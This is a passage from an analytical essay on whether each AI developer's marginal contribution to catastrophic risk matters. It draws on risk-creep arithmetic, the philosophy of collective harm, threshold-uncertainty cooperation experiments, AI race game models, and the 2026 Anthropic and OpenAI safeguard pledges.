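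Many accidental harms grow with the number of users instead. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the delusions that some people develop while talking to chatbots. If a careless rival has 10 million users and a company with 50 million lowers its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 60 million, even though the rival was already taking the same risk.

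Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for these accidents, because one airline's crashes don't replace another's, but less well for an attacker who needs only one unprotected model.

A company that weakens its safeguards may also create evidence that could be used against it in court. Because it introduced those safeguards, it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Williams and colleagues think this could make it easier to hold the company liable.

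### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with rivals can erode safety even when every company judges its own effect correctly. In a race to the bottom, one careless company lowers the standard and the rest follow for fear of losing business, as in the example where the total reached 38.3%. Risk can also build up more slowly, when many companies make decisions that each add a little and nobody reacts because no single decision looks alarming. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

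The choice of baseline affects how visible the creep is. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently state which one they use. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, the risk each model adds can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

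Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 1% a year in 2023. Companies agree to release a model only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the risk from models already available. Five companies then each release two models a year, and every release adds 0.4 points.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
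| 7 | 3.8% | 0.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 4.2% | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 (two years) | 9.0% | 0.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 30 (three years) | 13.0% | 0.4 points | 12.0 points |

All thirty releases pass the test, and the yearly risk rises thirteenfold. A company could also get a larger increase past the test by splitting it into smaller releases. A single release that added 4 points would fail, but ten releases in quick succession that added 0.4 points each would all pass. Krueger makes this objection and points out that a limit on how fast each company may add risk would need to account for the number of companies, since ten companies that may each add one point a year may add ten points between them.

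The marginal effects in this example are all correct, and they sum to the whole increase, which they would not do if the harm were overdetermined. The mistake is to treat an effect as acceptable because it is below half a percentage point. If the attack would kill 30 million people, as in the earlier comparison with COVID-19, then an increase of 0.4 percentage points means 120,000 expected deaths a year. A company that weighed those deaths against the benefits of its model would count as many at the thirtieth release as at the first, and would have no reason to approve either without scrutiny.

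A pre-AI baseline shows how the increases add up. If the companies had agreed to stay within 3 points of the 2023 level, they would have had to stop after the seventh release. But the baseline overstates the effect of a single decision. The eighth release would take the total to 3.2 points above the 2023 level, but withholding it would prevent only 0.4 points of that, or even less if someone outside the agreement was about to publish an equivalent model.

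Companies can use both baselines, and Anthropic does to some extent. It still defines one of its biological thresholds partly by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but it allows arguments about competitors when deciding whether to go ahead. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, publish more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. That would stop a company from falling below the standard, but the companies in the table could all keep the promise while the risk rose to 13%.

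OpenAI has since asked for a standard that doesn't depend on each company's judgement of its rivals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines" for the rigour of safeguards, partly to solve collective action problems. If those baselines applied regardless of what rivals did, a careless company could no longer lower the standard for everyone else. But they would limit the total risk only if they also became stricter as models became more numerous and capable.

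## Where do comparisons with pollution, meat purchases and voting fail?

Pollution, meat purchases and voting are the usual examples of actions where each person seems to make no difference. They involve huge crowds, in which nobody reacts to any particular person. Some AI risks have the same structure, but a catastrophe that depends on a few leading developers differs in several ways. One is that developers may react to each other. The companies in the last section, for example, have written rules for what to do if a rival drops its safeguards.

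| | Carbon emissions | Meat purchases | Voting | A single AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | billions | billions | up to hundreds of millions | a few leading developers |
| Do thresholds recur? | harm is mostly gradual, perhaps with some tipping points | yes, with each new order | no, one per election | no |
| Does harm keep rising with the total? | yes | yes, in steps | no, a majority of one is enough | no |
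| What do actors know? | roughly what a tonne costs | little about the total or the thresholds | the threshold exactly and the total roughly | the total roughly and the threshold hardly at all |
| Do they react to one another? | hardly at all | only through prices | hardly at all | yes, directly |

The table treats carbon emissions as a problem for individuals. Governments negotiating over emissions are much more like AI developers, because there are few of them, some are very large, and each watches what the others do.

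### AI harms that build up like emissions

The comparison with emissions works well for harms that grow with use, such as those from chatbots' bad health advice. Each conversation that wouldn't otherwise have happened adds about the same expected harm, regardless of how much harm rival chatbots cause.

The harm from each unit of carbon emissions can also be roughly estimated. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, cites John Broome's calculation that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. Flying from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does tens of dollars of damage.

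A short pleasure drive may do too little damage to notice, but Spiekermann points out that one can instead judge the driver's emissions for the whole year. A large developer rarely has this problem, because one decision about its product affects millions of conversations.

Small customers of AI companies can fairly be compared to people buying meat, because they know just as little about their suppliers' plans. Voting is a weaker comparison because voters, unlike AI developers, know exactly where the threshold is.

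### Harms too small to notice

A threshold might not seem essential for pollution, meat purchases or voting. If pollution gets worse gradually, perhaps each polluter does a tiny amount of harm, or none at all.

Kagan distinguishes triggering cases, such as the overfished lake, from cases of imperceptible difference, in which every act changes something, but too little for anyone to notice. His example of the second kind is thousands of factories that together darken the sky, although none puts more than one particle into anyone's field of view.

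Parfit's harmless torturers are the best-known example. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine connected to a victim. Each switch increases the current by too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause excruciating pain. If the badness of pain lies in how it feels, each torturer can say that flipping his switch made nothing worse. Considering expected effects doesn't change this, because he had no chance of making the pain worse.

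Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Asked whether he is in pain with no switches flipped, the victim answers "no". If no single switch changes how he feels, he must keep giving that answer as the switches are flipped one by one, up to a thousand. But with a thousand flipped he answers "yes", so at least one switch must change his answer. The change may be slight, such as a first moment of hesitation. He may also miss it when he compares two neighbouring settings directly, and notice it only when he compares each of them with no current.

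If that is right, the torturers are in the same position as the butcher's customers. Suppose the pain increases in 20 equal steps spread evenly over the thousand switches. A torturer who doesn't know where the steps are has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a twentieth of the pain, so their expected contribution is a thousandth of the pain.

Nefsky disputed this argument in a 2011 reply to Kagan. As Spiekermann summarizes her objection, Kagan too quickly dismisses series in which no single act adds to the harm that anyone perceives. Spiekermann uses colour to explain how such a series might be possible. One patch can look the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, although the first and third look different. If "hurts just as much as" works the same way, every pair of neighbouring settings can feel equally painful even though the two ends of the series don't.

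Hedden agrees with Kagan that if each outcome is exactly as good as the one before, the last must be exactly as good as the first. But he thinks Kagan's conclusion can fail in another way. Two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't exactly equal, as some people would say of two very different careers. A series of outcomes could then get worse overall without any single step making things worse. Hedden argues that, under a suitable decision theory, people should still usually do their part.

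This dispute matters for haze and mild pain, where the harm consists in how something looks or feels. It matters much less for a catastrophe that kills people, because whether the catastrophe happens doesn't depend on anyone's perception, even if a contribution is as small as one chip. The expected effect also doesn't require a sharp threshold. If each chip raises the probability of catastrophe by a billionth, nobody will notice the increase, but a billion such increases add up to a certainty.

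Some AI harms could build up gradually, as haze does. If machine-written text slowly makes online information less reliable, readers may never notice the effect of one more article. People who agree with Nefsky would then need another reason to object to publishing it.

### Direct and induced effects

The expected-effect formula in the first section holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Spiekermann describes the same assumption in the ethics of collective harm, and explains that it appeals because people should answer for the difference they can control. The assumption is nearly true for a driver, because her staying at home won't lead other drivers to do the same. But a developer that can change what its rivals do has some control over their behaviour, so the difference it can make includes its effect on them.

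Its full effect is therefore the sum of two parts:

Direct effect = risk after the act, if the others don't react − risk before the act

Induced effect = risk after the others react − risk if they don't react

The induced effect can be larger than the direct effect and have the opposite sign. Suppose developers A and B are each equally likely to build a very powerful AI system first, and the first system determines what happens to everyone. A's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and B's a 40% chance. Because its system would be safer, A decides to speed up.

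| Situation | Chance that A is first | Risk from A's system | Risk from B's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A speeds up | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| A speeds up and B doesn't react | 75% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| B catches up, and both do less testing | 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

A's decision directly lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, but its induced effect raises the risk by 15 points, for a net increase of 10 points. A could be right that it is safer than B and that being first would help, and still raise the risk by trying to be first.

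The effect also depends on how B reacts. If B tests less but doesn't catch up, B's risk has to rise above 60% before A's decision does more harm than good. If B catches up completely, A gains nothing, and any reduction in testing by either one makes the world more dangerous.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country can't treat its opponent's choice as fixed, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The paper is responding to people who favour racing, who tend to describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country should race whatever its opponent does. The objection is good if the opponent has been holding back, but if the opponent is already moving as fast as it can, racing will do little to speed it up.

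The effect also depends on what rivals can see. A secret purchase of chips can't provoke rivals until they find out about it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions earlier models in which players who know too much about a rival's progress may spend less on safety. But a company that wants others to copy its restraint has to let them see it.

### Why the location of the threshold affects cooperation

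Actors' reactions to one another could also help them avoid a catastrophe together. This may depend on how precisely they all know the threshold. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg showed this with a ten-player game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips stand for cuts in emissions, and every chip bought earns each player €0.05. If the group buys too few chips, a catastrophe costs each player €15.

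Suppose everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips. If each player buys 15, each spends €6. A player who then buys none saves €6 but causes the catastrophe, and so loses €15 plus €0.75 in payments for the missing chips. But if nobody else is buying, one player can't prevent the catastrophe with 20 chips and does best to keep the money. The players therefore have a coordination problem, like the stag hunt in the last section.

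If the required number is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The group can't get above 100 without €1 chips. Each of those lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for every euro spent. The ten players together get back €2 per chip, so they would all be better off if everyone bought the chips, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

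A wider range of possible thresholds lowers the density f(S), the chance that the next unit decides the outcome. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses the same reasoning to find the width at which cooperation should fail. If the range is 10 chips wide, one chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and returns €1.55 to its buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip returns €0.80, which is less than it costs. The break-even width is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

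### What happened when students played the game

In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students in Magdeburg play the game for real money, with ten groups in each of four versions. Before buying chips, each player proposed a group target and said how many they would buy, but neither statement was binding.

When players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. The other twenty groups knew the threshold only to be somewhere between 100 and 200, and all of them suffered the catastrophe. It was certain for sixteen of them, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Players who knew the loss but not the threshold proposed an average group target of 166 chips and pledged nearly 16 each, but contributed fewer than 8.

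The 2014 paper covers 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | none | 18% |

Cooperation fell sharply between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, and therefore they don't count as a replication.

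Taken at face value, this is discouraging for AI. The students needed to know the threshold to within a few percent, but someone with the log-uniform belief from the earlier examples doesn't know it to within a factor of a hundred. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. This made joining worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined too.

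But unlike AI companies, all ten students had the same money, the same options and the same potential loss, and none could win a market by holding back. They also knew a catastrophe would follow if they did nothing, while AI companies disagree about whether there is a threshold. The result for uncertain losses may not apply to AI companies either, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €6 it cost to prevent it.

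The students also chose only once, so they couldn't react to what others had done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game, played by 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and lost 90% of any money they had left if the group missed the threshold.

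When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three of ten raised $120, the average threshold. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When it narrowed to $108–132, seven of ten raised at least $120, but when it narrowed to $84–156, only four did. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the seven raised $132, the amount that guaranteed a group's safety, or $22 each.

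Repeated play seems to have made uncertainty less damaging. Groups that never received a warning contributed $101 on average, compared with $119 when the threshold was known. Under the model in Hurlstone and colleagues, self-interested players would have contributed only about $11. AI companies also meet repeatedly, so there is some reason to hope they would do better than the students in Magdeburg.

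### Models of AI races

In the climate games, players only lose money by contributing, but models of AI races add a prize for getting ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The highest score wins, and if the winner's system causes a disaster, everyone gets nothing. If the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and its rival takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win, which means about a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If the rival had chosen a level of 0.5, the leader could have chosen almost 0.7.

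In other models, a developer's unsafe choices endanger only that developer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and save money, but only they bear the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The companies don't know how many rounds the race will last, and when it ends, only the winner can lose everything because of its unsafe choices.

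*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates when safety is stable in a race of this kind between two companies, meaning that neither would gain by changing its own strategy. The payoffs below follow from its formulas and assume that each company is either always safe or always unsafe.

| Risk to an unsafe winner | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Stable outcomes |
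|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | both unsafe |
| 70% | 59 | 36.5 | 20.4 | 5.4 | both safe, or both unsafe |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | both safe |

At 30%, each company gains by cutting corners whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. Between about 52% and 92%, each does best by copying the other. Above 92%, each does better by being safe, whatever its rival does.

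That last result depends on the risk being private. Suppose instead that a disaster destroys both companies, and that it is just as likely whether one company is unsafe or both are. At a 95% risk, a safe company facing an unsafe rival can then expect only 0.27 instead of 5.4, because the rival's disaster will probably destroy it too. If it is unsafe as well, it can expect 3.4. Both companies being unsafe is now stable at any risk below 100%. Extending the danger to both companies removes the reason to be careful alone, because one company's caution no longer makes the disaster less likely. Holding back achieves nothing for the same reason when a harm is overdetermined.

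If both companies start out safe, however, neither gains by cutting corners when the risk is above about 52%, whether the disaster is private or shared. So a race can be stable without being inevitable, and the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this choice over time. Two firms can race or pause, while the level of capability that safety research can handle rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally capable firms pause if they are only slightly above the level, but race if they are far above it.

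This is probably partly because firms further beyond the safe level have to wait longer for safety research to catch up. If research advances by half a unit a year, firms one unit beyond the safe level have to wait two years, while firms three units beyond have to wait six. In the model, each extra unit can also add less risk than the one before, so a firm already far beyond the safe level may have little to lose by going further.

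In this model, faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pausing. But racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development. Under a further condition on how the firms value future profits, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start level at the edge of safety.

Real AI developers are rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes the gap between two countries as a variable, because the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more players, including private companies and smaller states. It also assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate, which leaves out a company's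 choice to spend more on safety research.

None of these models can predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do, because their results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose. They are more useful for identifying what a company needs to find out, such as whether its rivals would suffer from the same disaster and how far ahead those rivals think they are.

### Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's reply

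In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* explains that he meant slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed on its own to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and pledged to match that commitment.

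This is at least an example of one large developer responding publicly to another's decision. A supermarket's other customers don't respond publicly when one shopper gives up chicken. A developer that assumes its decisions won't change what its rivals do should take this example into account.

It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's commitment caused OpenAI's. OpenAI had already published plans for pacing development in August, when it disclosed its concerns about Astra, and both companies may have been responding to the same events. The effect through OpenAI also depends on whether it keeps its pledge. Suppose embedded evaluators would lower the risk from each company by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have invited them without Anthropic's example, and a 60% chance that it will follow through. Anthropic's commitment then lowers the risk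 by 0.2 points directly and by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.06 points, through OpenAI.

The pledges don't show that either company would slow down if the other did. Inviting evaluators costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model, so a rival can match it much more easily. But evaluators inside both companies could make a later agreement to slow down more credible. The students in Magdeburg couldn't check a pledge before spending their own money, and when the threshold was very uncertain, most broke their own pledges.

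### Is one company's choice evidence about the others?

If the two companies were responding to the same events, their choices might have been similar without either influencing the other. A company could then learn something about its rivals from its own decision. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that when two people who think alike face a prisoner's dilemma, one person's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate too, even if they can't communicate.

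Philosophers disagree about whether a correlation between similar actors' choices gives any of them a reason to cooperate. In causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, while in evidential decision theory, what the act indicates matters too. Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy 10 units of compute while nine similar companies secretly make the same decision. It thinks each of the others has a 55% chance of buying if it buys and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Its own purchase adds 10 units, and it expects the others to buy 9 more units in total if it buys than if it doesn't (nine companies, 10 units each, ten percentage points). If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 units, buying raises the risk of crossing it by 1 percentage point, but indicates a risk 1.9 percentage points higher than if the company didn't buy.

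The marginal effect, as defined at the beginning, is the 1%. The company's decision doesn't put chips in anyone else's data centre, and it can't change choices the others have already made. An evidential decision theorist would use the 1.9%, but would still need to show that the companies' choices are correlated that strongly. The correlation comes from things the companies share, such as a worrying test result or pressure from investors. Once a company has seen how strongly the result affects its own thinking, it may learn little more about the others from its final decision. Companies with different finances or leaders may also be less alike than they think.

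A company can still use its own reasoning to improve its forecast of R. Suppose it thinks the threshold is close to 105, with a standard deviation of 5, and expects the others to hold 60 units. Adding 10 looks safe, because a total of 70 is far below the threshold. Then it notices that the other nine companies would find its main argument for buying, that 10 units are too few to matter, just as convincing. If they all buy, R is 90 rather than 60, and the company's own purchase adds almost 16 percentage points to the risk. Both theories accept this correction, because the company revises its estimate of what the others will do before it makes its own choice.
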